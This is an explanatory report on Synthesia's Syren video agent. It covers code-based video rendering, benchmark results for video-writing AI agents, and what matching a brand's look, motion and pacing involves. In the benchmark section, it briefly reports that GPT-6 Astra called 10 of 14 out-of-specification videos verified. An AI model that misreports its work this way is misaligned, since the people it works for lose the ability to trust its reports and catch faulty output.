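# Syren, Synthesia's AI engine for on-brand video

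## What Syren is and how it came about

Syren is an AI system for making videos. The London company Synthesia released it on 9 October 2026. A user types a description of the video and can attach a document, a slide deck, a YouTube link or any other video they like for Syren to work from. In *Introducing Syren*, Synthesia promises a video within minutes that matches a brand's look, motion and pacing.

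Syren produces a complete video. According to Synthesia's *Free AI Video Generator*, the company's fullest account of the product, it writes the script, designs the scenes and adds a voiceover and music while the user watches the video take shape. The user can then ask in the chat for changes, such as a shorter introduction or a different voice, and download the video when it looks right. Videos can be up to 60 minutes long on some subscription plans, but for anything over 15 minutes the user has to confirm a plan for the video before Syren starts building it. Synthesia's example prompts are mostly for ordinary office tasks, such as a training video on secure passwords or a one-minute message for a sales representative to send after a demonstration.

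Almost all public information about Syren comes from Synthesia. Two months after the release, no independent news outlet seems to have reported on it. Synthesia advertises a score of 4.7 out of 5 from the review site G2, but that score is for its whole platform, which is years older than Syren.

### The company

Researchers from universities including Stanford, University College London and the Technical University of Munich founded Synthesia in 2017 (GZERO Media, 2024). The company first worked with film studios and in advertising, according to investor GV's profile of the chief executive, *Victor Riparbelli*. It became known for avatars, synthetic presenters that speak a typed script with matching lip movements and gestures. A GZERO Media journalist who made an avatar of himself in 2024 described it as a digital puppet that said whatever he wrote for it.

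A company with a lot of routine information to pass on can use this to make a compliance course or a welcome video for new staff without a camera or an actor, and change a sentence later by editing the text. In *Synthesia*, a conference keynote, Agapito and Ferrari (2024) called this script-to-video technique the core of the company's technology and counted more than 50,000 client companies. Ferrari is Synthesia's director of science. By November 2026, Synthesia was claiming more than two million users and 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue. Synthesia requires explicit consent from everyone whose face or voice it uses, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm.

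Synthesia's revenue reached $113.2 million in 2025, 94% more than the year before, while its loss before tax widened from $59.2 million to $69.9 million. These figures come from accounts filed at Companies House, the UK company register, and appear in Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*. Investors put in $200 million in a Series E round that valued the company at $4 billion, according to the software directory entry *Synthesia Studio*.

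### Some terms

Rendering means turning a description of a scene into the images a viewer sees. For example, the description might specify a blue bar that grows to a certain height over two seconds, and the renderer computes each frame of that movement.

A video model, by contrast, is a neural network that produces the pixels of a clip directly, usually from a sentence or a picture. Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance are examples. Synthesia offers several such models in a separate tab, where each generates a fixed eight-second clip, according to Synthesia's *AI Playground*. A clip of that length is one shot, so somebody still has to write a script, decide which shots it needs, put them in order and add a voice.

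Synthesia's answer to that is an AI agent, a program that carries out the steps towards a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only give advice. Farley's *How do I create a Studio video using Assistant?* uses "agentic" in much the same sense for another Synthesia tool, meaning that the software can write a script or create visuals for the user, within the limits of what Synthesia has enabled.

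A Brand Kit is a company's stored set of logos, colours, fonts and avatars, which Synthesia can apply to a video. Synthesia's *Brand kits* also lists a corner style, from square to fully round.

Studio is the editor Synthesia had before Syren. Users build a video scene by scene, placing avatars, text and pictures on a canvas and writing the avatars' scripts. A Studio video can have up to 150 scenes and last up to four hours, according to Synthesia's *Video Creation*. Syren has not replaced Studio, which users can still choose from a menu in the prompt box.

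### From documents to whole videos

Synthesia had been automating the work around the avatar since at least 31 January 2024, when it launched the AI Video Assistant. Solai (2024), in *Introducing AI Video Assistant*, presented the tool as a way to skip the script and the layout. It wrote a script from an uploaded document or a public link, up to 4,500 words. The user then picked a template and adjusted the text to an audience, an objective or a tone.

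Its successor, called simply Assistant, works by conversation. Synthesia's documentation already listed it in May 2026, and the company promoted a new version around the start of September in *Turn a prompt or a document into a video*. Assistant accepts a prompt, files and links together. It drafts an outline, which the user can edit before Assistant builds a first draft of the scenes in Studio. Synthesia's *Assistant* describes a screen with the script on the left, the pictures in the middle and the chat on the right, where the user can type requests such as "make this shorter". The result is still a Studio video made of scenes in a template, and the user can open any scene and rearrange it by hand.

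Synthesia's *Motion Graphics*, which introduced the other forerunner of Syren, described a weakness of templates. Showing a process or a timeline on screen had always required a designer, it said, so most teams settled for bullet points, and the results looked like "narrated slide decks". The new feature would generate motion graphics, meaning animated text, charts and diagrams, from the script. A list of figures would become a chart, and a procedure would become a flow diagram. The model behind this feature was called SyRen, with a capital R.

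Synthesia did not date that announcement, but it was online by late July 2026. In May, Synthesia already had documentation for motion graphics, but its index did not mention SyRen and described the AI Playground as a place for other companies' models only. The motion graphics feature therefore came before the name SyRen, which probably became public between May and late July.

Syren, with a small r, followed on 9 October. Synthesia said that the user describes the video, attaches links or documents, and "Syren directs the whole thing". The company writes this date as 10/9/26, and other entries in its updates, such as 10/30/2026, show that the month comes first.

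### SyRen and Syren

Synthesia has described the thing or things with this name in three ways, and the descriptions do not mean the same.

In the summer, SyRen was described as an "AI rendering model for generating video scenes", meaning a component that produces the animation to go with a script or request. The description doesn't cover writing the script, choosing the music or discussing changes.

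In November, Synthesia called Syren an "AI video agent", which has a much larger job than a renderer. It plans, writes and voices the video, and revises it on request. Since November, Syren has also had a cinematic mode in which ByteDance's model, Seedance, makes the scenes. Because Syren uses another company's model for some of its scenes, it cannot be identical to Synthesia's own renderer, though the two may have parts in common.

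The product page's term, "AI video engine", is harder to define. An engine is normally an internal part that drives something else. Synthesia used the word in that sense in the summer, when it wrote that SyRen would be the engine for layouts, scenes and "almost everything you see on screen". On the product page, however, the word refers to what the customer uses, with its prompt box and finished videos.

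The agent probably grew out of the model. Their names differ only in one capital letter, and Synthesia announced in the summer that SyRen would change how people create video within a year. The preview image for the Syren product page also has "SyRen2" in its file name, though that is weak evidence.

But if this was a renaming, it did not replace the old name. In documentation updated in November, Synthesia still calls the motion graphics generator "Synthesia's SyRen model", and its video generator page presents the AI Playground as available alongside Syren. Both names were thus in use at the same time, SyRen for a model that makes a graphic and Syren for an agent that makes a video. Judging by the names and the summer's plans, Syren most likely uses SyRen, or a later version of it, to draw its designed scenes, but none of these descriptions covers how the two connect.

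When Synthesia (2025) announced version 3.0 of its platform on 1 October 2025, it used the term "video agents" for avatars that appear inside a video and hold live conversations with the viewer, as reported in The Decoder's *Synthesia rolls out version 3.0 of its video avatar platform*. Syren instead works for the person making the video, so older articles about Synthesia's video agents are not about Syren.

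### Changes since the release

Synthesia kept adding to Syren in the weeks after 9 October. The dates below come mainly from Synthesia's *Product updates* (2026). Some October additions have no exact date. The best evidence for these is *Synthesia Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's notes by the aggregator Releasebot, which gives the day it first saw each one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Source |
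|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Release of Syren | Synthesia |
| 16 October | Release note on making and editing Syren videos from ChatGPT and Claude, as a public beta | Releasebot |
| By 30 October | Brand Kits in Syren, for Enterprise customers | Releasebot |
| By 30 October | Synthesia's stock avatars as presenters | Releasebot |
| By 30 October | Conversion of PowerPoint decks; Moodboards, a choice of three creative directions before Syren builds the video | Releasebot |
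| 29 October | Personal Avatars, which look and sound like the user | Synthesia |
| 30 October | Drawing on a frame to show what should change; remaking an existing Synthesia video | Synthesia |
| 3 November | Avatars that interact with their surroundings, or with each other in one shot | Synthesia |
| 6 November | Uploading files to Syren from ChatGPT and Claude | Synthesia |
| 10 November | Cinematic mode with Seedance | Synthesia |
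| 18 November | Announcement of the Claude connector | Synthesia |

Two of the October entries suggest that Syren, surprisingly, could not use Brand Kits or stock avatars at first. Synthesia sells Syren as a maker of on-brand video, yet the release note on Brand Kits reads "now Syren follows them too". Another note says that Syren videos "can now feature" stock avatars, the company's best-known product, which customers already knew as presenters from Studio.

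The Claude connector, which lets people order a video from inside Anthropic's chatbot, also predates its announcement. Synthesia had opened a public beta of the connector by 2 October, a week before Syren came out, and Claude users could join by entering a server address themselves.

Syren was released in October, but many people will first see the November version. The comparison videos on Synthesia's video generator page date from November, and the page describes avatars and other features added after the launch. A review or demonstration from mid-October would cover a product with noticeably fewer features.

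## How Syren makes video by writing code

According to Synthesia's *Pricing that scales with your needs*, the user describes the video and Syren "writes it as code and renders it live in front of you". A Syren video therefore begins as a program that specifies what appears on the screen and when, and a renderer draws the pictures from it. Video models such as Veo and Seedance generate video without writing such a program first. Synthesia has disclosed no technical details about how Syren makes a video beyond the description quoted here.

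Code matters more for a video's details than for its length. It affects whether a label is legible, whether a bar in a chart has the right length, and whether a user can correct one thing without changing everything around it. When Synthesia compares Syren with video generation models, it stresses that they make only short clips, but an agent could also build a long video by joining those clips.

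Synthesia has not named the language model that writes the code or said whether it trained one for the purpose. It also has not published the code format, the renderer or a sample program. Customers download the finished video without the code used to make it. It is also unclear how much of a typical video comes from code, because neural networks generate the avatars and cinematic-mode scenes.

Synthesia's motion graphics feature was the first to use the SyRen model. Synthesia said in the summer that users can correct the wording of a finished graphic in a side panel without generating the graphic again. That would be difficult if the graphic existed only as pixels, so SyRen probably stores the wording as text. It is not known whether Syren builds its scenes in the same way.

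Other companies and researchers have described their code-to-video systems in detail. Their accounts show how the method works and where it tends to fail, but not which choices Synthesia made.

### From a web page to a video file

HeyGen, a competitor of Synthesia, gives away *HyperFrames*, software that treats a video as a web page written in HTML. It uses HTML because language models already write it well. Extra attributes on each element set its timing. In an example from HeyGen, a title has a start of 1 and a duration of 4, so it appears after one second and stays for four. A five-second video clip runs behind it, with music at half volume.

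HyperFrames normally animates elements within a scene using GSAP, an animation library that can calculate where every element belongs at any moment. The renderer needs this because it never plays the page in real time. A browser playing an animation in real time skips a few frames when the computer is busy. People rarely notice this on a website, but a video file needs every frame, usually 30 per second.

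Russo (2026), in *HTML to Video Was Not Easy*, describes HeyGen's solution, which runs like this for a ten-second video:

1. The renderer sets the page to time zero, and the browser puts every element where it should be at that moment.
2. The renderer takes a picture of the page.
3. It moves the page forward by a thirtieth of a second, takes another picture, and continues until it has 300.
4. FFmpeg, a free program for processing video, turns the pictures into a video file.

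A complicated picture can take a long time to draw this way and still last exactly a thirtieth of a second in the finished video.

The person or AI agent making the video can preview it before the file is ready. HyperFrames can show the same page in a browser, and dragging along the timeline moves the page to the chosen moment, just as the renderer would. A product could render video "live" this way, but Synthesia has not explained what it means by "live".

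HeyGen took many of these techniques from Remotion, an older system it had used for its own products. Remotion also draws pages in a browser and takes screenshots of them, but its users write the video in React, a popular tool for building websites from reusable components. According to Russo, this limited the AI agent. Russo says the videos became more repetitive as HeyGen added rules to keep the agent's code working, and became varied again when HeyGen returned to plain HTML. HeyGen has published no measurements of this effect, and it now promotes a rival to Remotion. If Russo is right, the format of the code affects how varied the videos look, so Syren's undisclosed format could matter even to customers who never see the code.

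When Remotion renders on a server, it can take an exact screenshot of whatever the browser displays. It can also render inside the user's own browser, but a web page can't take a screenshot of itself. According to Remotion's *How client-side rendering works*, the software instead finds each element on the page for every frame, calculates its position and draws a copy of it on a blank canvas, drawing text word by word. This works for only some of the styles that web pages can use, so a design that looks right when rendered on a server may not render correctly in the user's browser.

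### Getting the same picture every time

HyperFrames and Remotion are both deterministic, meaning the same program produces the same pictures on every run. Otherwise, a scene the user had already approved could change slightly after a correction elsewhere, and the preview might not match the finished file.

Browsers are not built for it, because they load fonts, decode images and draw the page at the same time, and the order in which these jobs finish can affect what is on the screen. Most of Russo's account describes the resulting faults and how HeyGen fixed them.

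Early versions of HeyGen's software captured some frames too soon, so text was missing or a shape still had its starting colour. The same frame would come out right on a second attempt. HeyGen first made the software wait for signs that the page was ready. It later switched to a Chrome command that lays out, paints and captures exactly one frame, then stops.

The command also stopped Chrome from doing anything between frames, so a page that was still loading its fonts never finished. HeyGen's renderer therefore sends Chrome a command about 30 times a second during loading, which keeps it running without producing any pictures.

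Video clips inside the page needed another solution because a browser's video player drops frames when it falls behind. Before rendering starts, FFmpeg unpacks each clip into still images, 150 for a five-second clip. The renderer then hides the player and shows the matching still in its place for each frame.

HyperFrames also prevents some smaller faults. Fonts from Google's servers could arrive late, so it stores copies inside the page. Two calculations of the same moment could differ by a tiny fraction of a second and shift something by a pixel, so the software rounds each timestamp to the nearest frame. A video's code also may not read the computer's clock, download anything during rendering, or use random numbers that change from run to run.

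HyperFrames can fully control the browser only on Linux. On Mac and Windows, it still uses the older method of waiting until the page seems ready. HeyGen uses Linux for its own production work, so customers of a service like this would not normally notice the difference. HeyGen, an established video company, took about a year to get from its first attempts to a system it was satisfied with, and much of the difficulty was in the renderer rather than the AI.

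### An example: a growing bar

The following example is an illustration and not Syren's code. A video about sales contains a bar that grows from nothing to its full width *W* in three seconds, at 30 frames a second. Its width after *t* seconds is

*w*(*t*) = *W*(1 − (1 − *t*/3)³)

The part in the inner brackets is the share of the time that remains. After one second, two thirds of the time remains, and two thirds cubed is 8/27, or about 30 per cent. The bar is therefore 30 per cent short of its full width. If the full width is 900 pixels, the bar grows as follows:

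| Frame | Time | Share of full width | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0% | 0 pixels |
| 30 | 1 s | 70% | 633 pixels |
| 60 | 2 s | 96% | 867 pixels |
| 90 | 3 s | 100% | 900 pixels |

The bar starts at three times its average speed and slows smoothly to a stop. Animators call this easing out, and it looks more natural than growth at a constant speed. A program for it could look like this:

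```
const fullWidth = 900;
const colour = "blue";

function drawBar(frame) {
  const t = Math.min(frame / 30, 3);
  bar.style.width = fullWidth * (1 - (1 - t / 3) ** 3) + "px";
  bar.style.background = colour;
}
```

To make the bar green, the user or an AI agent changes "blue" to "green" in the second line. The calculation of the width does not involve the colour, so the bar is still 633 pixels wide at frame 30 and 867 at frame 60. The title, the background and the timing of the voiceover stay the same as well. Frame 0 does not change at all, because the bar has no width yet. In the later frames, only the pixels of the bar are different. (Compression of the finished video can add faint differences around the bar, because video files store approximations of the pictures.)

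*CodeReel* (2026) presents a way for video-writing agents to reuse exactly the frames that an edit leaves unchanged, so only the changed frames need to be drawn again.

Corrections to the data work in a similar way. Suppose the bar stands for sales of 45 million, at 20 pixels per million, but the correct figure is 40 million. The bar's full width becomes 800 pixels, and it reaches 563 pixels at frame 30, with the same timing as before. The label also changes if the program takes it from this figure, but if the agent typed it separately, it may no longer match the bar. *CodeReel* includes an automatic check for bars out of proportion to their labels.

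With a video model, the user would have to request a new clip with a green bar. Such models typically start from random noise and turn it step by step into a clip that fits the description. The bar's width is not stored anywhere as a number. The new bar may well be green, but it may also grow at a different speed or stop at a different point, and the label may be misspelt. A tool that edits the existing clip could preserve more of it, but someone would still have to watch the result to check whether anything else had changed.

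Lin (2026) makes the same comparison in *Reels-RSI*, a study of short explainer videos written as code. Lin writes that people can check a video model's work only by watching the video, whereas they can also read and test a program. In a simple test of repeatability, Lin's software assembled a finished video's program a second time, and the result was byte-for-byte identical.

Making a video with code doesn't guarantee that its content is true. If an agent misreads the sales figure in a customer's document, the code will draw the wrong bar every time. But the wrong number is written in the program, where a person or another piece of software can find it.

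### How well language models write video code

*Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) tested the idea on teaching videos. The system divides the work among three AI agents. A planner turns the topic into an outline and then a storyboard. A coder writes a program for each section and repairs it when it fails to run, and a critic checks the resulting video and corrects the layout. The programs use Manim, a tool for mathematical animation.

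Like many language models, the critic may detect that a picture is in the wrong place but be unable to work out how far to move it. The researchers therefore divided the screen into a six-by-six grid. The model only has to choose a cell, and the software converts the choice into exact coordinates. A list of occupied cells helps the critic find free space.

The researchers used professional videos from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown for comparison. An AI judge scored each video's appearance and logic out of 100. An AI model, told to ignore what it already knew about the topic, then took a quiz to measure how much it could learn from the video.

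| Method | Judge's score | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3, a video model | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, writing the code alone | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with planner, coder and critic | 87.9 | 86.0 |
| Professional videos | 99.7 | 97.1 |

Veo 3's poor result is weak evidence against it, because its clips lasted only eight seconds, too short to explain a topic in calculus. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.1 are more informative, because they show how much a better way of working improved the same language model's results. When the researchers removed the planner from a version based on GPT-4.1, the judge's score fell from 79.0 to 38.1. Without the critic, it fell only to 72.5. At least by these measures, planning the video mattered more than polishing the layout.

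Forty people, mostly middle school pupils, also watched and rated the videos, in five groups that each saw one type of video. The group that saw the *Code2Video* versions made with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80.3 in the quiz, slightly better than the 78.8 for the professional videos. Viewers were much stricter than the AI judge about layout, giving these *Code2Video* versions 60.2 out of 100 compared with the judge's 90.6. They noticed text that was covered for only a moment, which the AI often missed.

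Those models are now more than a year old. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer systems on 239 tasks, including lessons, data stories and explanations of research papers. Each system had one hour to produce a finished video with sound. It could use a speech generator but no image or video model, so it had to draw every picture with code.

The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met all the core requirements in 76.3% of the tasks, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 74.5%. Claude's videos passed about 97% of the individual checks, but each task had 54 checks on average, and failing one core requirement meant failing the task. In a video of a Super Mario level, for example, Mario had to grow visibly after touching a mushroom. This strict standard is fairly realistic for a company that wants to publish a training video, because one wrong step in a safety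 procedure can make the whole video unusable.

Of the 2,151 runs, 224 produced no playable video, usually because the agent used its time poorly. It started the final rendering too late, chose a method that was too slow, or never started rendering. One agent checked its finished video twice, then began compressing it again a minute before the deadline and left a broken file. These failures may have little bearing on a commercial product like Syren, because the agents in the test had to build their own rendering software for every video, while a company can provide a renderer it has already tested.

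The agents' reports were not always reliable either. GPT-6 Astra delivered 14 videos that broke the technical specification, and its final reports described 10 of them as verified.

*Code2Video-Compass* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, which had to write each complete program in a single attempt, with no repairs. Remotion then rendered the programs. For tasks described only in words, between 52% and 94% of programs produced a playable video, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 was again the most reliable, but it failed in about one case in 18. In *VibeVideoBench*, where it could run its program and fix mistakes, it delivered all 239 videos. The two benchmarks used different tasks, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that being able to try again helps a lot.

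*Code2Video-Compass* also found that one model can make better videos than another but fail more often. Among the videos that worked, GPT-6 Astra's scored 4.19 out of 5 and Claude's scored 4.04. When failed attempts counted as zero, Claude led by 3.87 to 3.62. Scores generally fell as the videos became more complicated. One difficulty was keeping something consistent across many changes, such as a running total that appears early in a video and again near the end.

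### Typical mistakes and how to catch them

Layout is the best-documented weakness. *Code2Video*'s critic checked for overlapping elements, text hidden behind an animation, and large empty areas of the screen. *SGA* (2026), a study of teaching videos, also describes layout as the weakest part of automatic video code. A language model can specify a heading's position without measuring how much space the heading will take up in a given font, and a longer word or another language can make the heading overlap the picture next to it.

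Software can catch many such collisions without watching the video. The system in *SGA* calculates a rectangle around each element and tests whether any overlap. *CodeReel* has a longer list of checks, including some on timing. It reports text that disappears before anyone could read it, text that appears more than half a second before the narrator gets to it, and pictures still moving when the scene changes.

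Lin found that such checks can catch errors that people overlook. In one video, specks of chalk dust appeared too early because GSAP displays some elements from the first frame unless the code prevents it. Lin wrote an automatic rule to detect this error and ran it on older videos, where it found the error four times in two videos that a person had already reviewed and approved. No one could run a check like this on pixels alone. The main study covered only 23 videos, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are.

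Other faults are visible only in the finished pictures, and how much it helps to let an agent look at them is less clear. In *VibeVideoBench*, the agents looked at their own frames in 95% of the runs, but systems that looked more often did not make better videos. GPT-6 Astra had the highest quality score and looked at a median of three images per video. In *VibeVideoAgent* (2026), however, three leading models made better videos on the same 239 tasks when they had special tools for inspecting picture and sound, with a largest gain in overall quality of 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The second result is stronger evidence because it compares the same models with and without the tools. How an agent looks at its work probably matters more than how often.

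Language models are worse at writing code for motion than for still pictures. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026) had AI systems watch a video of an animated web page and write code to reproduce it. They copied the appearance fairly well but struggled with the movement. Synthesia invites Syren users to supply a video they like as an example to follow, and Syren will probably copy its colours and layout more easily than its movement.

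Synthesia has not said which, if any, of these checks Syren performs, and these tests did not include Syren. Customers should therefore check its videos for the faults common in other systems, especially covered text and labels that don't match the chart.

### The case against code

Runway, which develops video models, argues that code is a bad intermediate step. Its *Introducing Solaris* (2026) presents a model that generates the interface of an app or website frame by frame as someone uses it, with no program for the interface underneath. When the user drags a shirt off a rack in a virtual shop, the model generates the next frame directly.

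A designer can now use an image model to make a rich, detailed picture of an app, but a programmer or an AI system then has to translate the picture into code to make the app work. Runway argues that this translation loses some of the visual richness, because code is a simplified description of the picture, and also loses flexibility, because the code allows only actions that somebody thought of in advance. In Runway's view, a model that generates every frame itself avoids both losses because it skips the translation.

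A training video is supposed to be fixed before employees watch it. A company wants to approve its safety instructions beforehand and show every employee the same ones. Runway's objection that conventional software is inflexible, "frozen before any user arrives", therefore hardly applies to video.

The loss of visual richness is a more serious objection, but it depends on what the video shows. A bar chart loses nothing, because it consists of numbers, words and simple shapes that code can describe exactly. To show steam rising from a cup, or a nurse walking through a busy ward, a programmer would have to specify a great many details of light and movement, and the result would still look like animation. Language models' trouble copying motion in *AnimWeb-Bench* also supports Runway on this point, since some of the original is lost when they translate it into code.

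Runway acknowledges that generating every frame has drawbacks. Generated video has historically struggled to keep text, layout and the identity of objects stable, which is what an interface needs most. Small errors add up the longer the model runs. Generating every frame also still costs more than serving a page that was built once. Runway designed Solaris to hold its picture quality at 720p, which is lower than the full HD that most *VibeVideoBench* tasks required. These drawbacks are serious for a ten-minute compliance course full of headings and figures.

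The choice between code and generated video is also less strict than Runway suggests, because a web page can contain video clips. HyperFrames inserts these clips frame by frame, so a program can place generated footage behind a title that stays exact and easy to correct. The programmer loses control only over what happens inside the clip.

Some researchers combine the two methods more closely. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems in which a program determines where everything is and how it moves, and a video model then turns this rough version into realistic footage. In one of them, Code Video Model, an agent draws a few rough frames, compares them with the scene description and corrects the program before the compute-heavy generation starts. This should make the movement easier to control, although a neural network still produces the final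 pixels and can make mistakes.

Synthesia has not relied on code alone. It advertises the Seedance scenes in the cinematic mode as "higher-quality" and "lifelike", so it seems to agree with Runway about scenes that should look filmed.

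## What it means for a video to match a brand

In the product page description it supplies to search engines, Synthesia promises that Syren matches a brand's "look, motion and pacing". The headline on the page, "On-brand video from one prompt", is vaguer. The description does not define look, motion or pacing, so a customer has to define them before checking the promise.

A video's look can mean everything a viewer could judge from a still frame. Motion is how things move within a shot, and pacing is how the video divides its time. A video can match a brand in one of these and not in the others.

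### Look

Look covers colours, fonts, the logo and the layout, as well as less exact matters such as the style of the illustrations.

Colours are the easiest to check, because a brand's blue has a fixed code. Compression shifts colours slightly, so the blue in a finished video will rarely match that code exactly, and the check needs a tolerance. Colour scientists measure the difference between two colours in delta E, where a value of about 1 is barely visible. A company might accept anything below 3 on flat areas such as backgrounds and bars. The check is much less useful in photographs and filmed scenes, where shadows change the colours.

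Rules for logos can be just as exact. The *Media Kit* for Filament, a software project, requires clear space around the logo equal to the logo's height and forbids rotating or stretching the logo. A layout rule could set the width of the margins or the position of headings. Brand guidelines also commonly use words like "modern" and "clean", but two reviewers can easily disagree about them.

### Motion

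The growing bar from the earlier example shows why still frames are not enough. After one second it is 633 pixels wide, while a bar growing at constant speed would be 300. The widths differ by 225 pixels on average, a quarter of the full width. But both bars start at zero and reach 900 pixels after three seconds, so a reviewer who compared only the first and last frames would find no difference.

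A motion rule has to state what moves, how far, for how long and with what acceleration. For example, a company could require headings to slide in from the left over 0.4 seconds, slow down as they arrive, and never bounce. At 30 frames a second the slide takes 12 frames, which a reviewer can check one by one or with software that tracks the heading's position. Camera movements and transitions between shots need similar rules.

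Some rules written for still pictures also apply to motion. An opening in which Filament's logo spins into place would break the rule against rotation, even though the logo ends up upright and in the right colours.

### Pacing

The simplest measure of pacing is the average length of a shot. Suppose a company has two one-minute videos:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, fonts, logo and layout | The company's own | The company's own |
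| Length | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Shots | 12 | 5 |
| Average shot length | 5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Cuts | 11 | 4 |

The two videos look alike but are paced differently. If the company's approved videos average between four and six seconds a shot, only Video A's pacing is on-brand.

The average shot length can be misleading, however. Eleven two-second shots and one 38-second shot also make 12 shots in a minute, with an average of five seconds, but the video would feel nothing like Video A. The median, here two seconds, shows the difference, and a list of all the shot lengths is better still. Counting cuts also works badly for animated graphics. A chart can turn into a map and then into a list without a cut, so a reviewer of code-written video should also count each change of subject on the screen.

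Two narrations of the same script can last equally long but differ in pace. At 150 words a minute, a 150-word script fills a minute with steady speech and no pauses. At 180 words a minute, it takes 50 seconds and leaves ten for pauses, so the narration alternates between quick speech and silence. These figures don't transfer directly to other languages, because a translation may need more words, or longer ones, for the same scene. The narrator then has to speak faster or the shot has to last longer.

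Synthesia has used "pacing" in roughly this sense. When its Studio editor began letting users choose the duration of generated clips, such as four, six or eight seconds, Synthesia's *More control in Create with AI* presented this as more control over pacing. HeyGen's *Hands On Lab Guides* warn users that the company's AI video agent may make small pacing edits of its own, and call this "a feature, not a bug".

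### What Syren can learn from a Brand Kit

The Brand Kit is the best-documented way to give Syren a brand. The table combines Synthesia's list of what a kit can hold with its shorter list of what Syren uses.

| Part of the kit | What it can hold | Listed for Syren? |
|---|---|---|
| Logos | One for light backgrounds and one for dark | Yes |
| Colours | Up to 120, including gradients, combined into as many as 42 themes | Yes |
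| Fonts | Two, shared among five text styles | Yes |
| Corners | One of four styles | No |
| Avatars | Up to six | Yes, if compatible |
| Spaces, the backgrounds for avatars | Several | No |

Almost everything in a kit concerns how the video looks. The kit has no field for how long a heading takes to appear, how long a shot should last or how fast the narrator should speak. It also does not fully determine the presenter's voice, because Syren does not use the voice attached to a stock avatar in the kit.

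The kit also specifies little about layout. Assistant, the older chat tool, can use a company's own templates, which fix the layout. According to Synthesia's *Introducing Assistant*, the Brand Kit and templates carry across avatars, motion graphics and B-roll, the extra footage shown while someone speaks. Synthesia doesn't list custom templates for Syren. A company with strict layout rules may therefore get closer to its brand with Assistant, even though Synthesia sells Syren as the on-brand product.

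A user can create a kit just by typing the company's name, and an outside service, Brandfetch, supplies its colours and logos. Synthesia's *Create your company brand kit in one click* says the fonts are included as well, but Farley, in *How do I use a Synthesia brand kit?*, tells users to upload custom fonts by hand when they generate a kit from a web address. Every part of a kit is optional, and Synthesia will save an empty one, so a video "made with a Brand Kit" may have been made with a full set of brand rules, a few, or none.

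Administrators can require everyone to use an approved brand kit. With this setting on, users cannot choose fonts from outside the kit or switch to "no brand kit". If the kit contains no fonts or logos, users can choose those freely. They can also copy elements from one video to another. The setting prevents some mistakes, but Synthesia overstates its effect by saying it eliminates the risk of off-brand content, because the setting does not restrict motion, pacing or what the narrator says.

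Choosing a kit also removes Moodboards, Syren's choice of three creative directions. Studio's generator for single clips and pictures has a similar restriction, as users can choose either a Brand Kit, which supplies colours and fonts, or an artistic style such as "Comics". A company whose brand consists of comic-book drawings in its own colours would have to describe either the colours or the drawing style in the prompt.

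### What it can learn from decks and videos

A PowerPoint deck contains more information about layout than a Brand Kit does. The file stores a colour theme and fonts for headings and body text, and the slides show where the company puts its titles, pictures and page numbers. When a user imports a deck, Syren offers to keep its design, make a short version or redesign it with new visuals, according to the release notes copied by Releasebot. But slides often have no animations, and a slide has no natural duration, so Syren has to get most of the motion and nearly all of the pacing from somewhere else.

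Only a sample video contains all three. Synthesia invites users to share "any video you love". A company could also start from a video it has already approved, using the "Remix it" button that Synthesia added for remaking existing Synthesia videos.

Synthesia describes a sample video only as something for Syren "to work from", which could mean copying its facts, colours or rhythm. A user who attaches last year's safety film might want the same style with new content, or the same content in a new style, so it helps to state which in the prompt.

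Motion is probably the hardest of the three to learn from a sample, given the results of *AnimWeb-Bench*. Pacing should be easier in principle. Ordinary software can detect cuts and silences, and a transcript gives the number of words. If the median shot in the sample lasts four seconds, an agent could measure that and plan shots of similar length for the new video. Synthesia has published nothing that shows whether Syren does this.

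HeyGen's equivalent of the Brand Kit lets companies store more. *How to create a brand kit*, from HeyGen, describes places for brand images and videos alongside the logo, colours and fonts. Users do not have to attach a stored video every time, but storing it does not by itself mean that the software imitates its rhythm.

### The claim and the price table

As of late November 2026, the price table on Synthesia's website has a "Brand" row in its section on Syren. For every plan, from the free Basic plan to Enterprise, the entry is "Your brand colors", with no mention of fonts, logos, motion or pacing. Synthesia promises little more on its video generator page, where it says Syren will apply the customer's brand colours "from the first draft".

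Brand Kits explain most of the difference in look. They are listed separately in the price table and come only with the Team and Enterprise plans. Farley explains that a Syren user picks the kit from a menu in the prompt box before creating the video. Customers who have a kit therefore get logos and fonts as well as colours, and the "Brand" row probably describes the minimum that everyone gets. Synthesia may also have written that row before Syren could use Brand Kits and never updated it.

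Whether Team customers can use Brand Kits in Syren is less clear. The release note copied by Releasebot limited that use to Enterprise. The current documentation lists kits on both plans and describes their use in Syren without repeating the limit. The video generator page, however, lists them only as an Enterprise feature. A Team customer can check for the brand menu in the prompt box before paying for a year.

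Users on the cheaper plans have no kit to select. They can presumably name their colours in the prompt or attach a document that shows them. They can ask for a font in the same way, but the price table does not guarantee that they will get it.

Synthesia's earlier claim about motion graphics also had an exception. In the summer, Synthesia wrote that Brand Kit fonts and colours "are applied to every motion graphic". According to Synthesia's *AI Motion Graphics Generator*, this covered only graphics made from one of its 16 templates, and brand styling for custom graphics was "coming soon". The restriction seems to have been temporary, because according to *Motion*, Synthesia's documentation for the feature, Enterprise customers can choose a Brand Kit for a custom graphic. In each case, the brand supplies the fonts and colours, and Synthesia's software determines the movement.

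The help pages explain the missing fonts and logos but not motion and pacing, for which Synthesia's documentation lists no Brand Kit setting. Syren may well pick up some of both from a sample video or a careful prompt. Without those, "your brand's motion" most likely promises only movement generated to suit the brand.

### Brands without motion rules

Many companies have never decided how their headings should move. Filament's published rules cover logos, mascots, colours and fonts, which is typical of a small organisation. Some larger organisations, such as the computer maker Lenovo, have a separate style guide for video.

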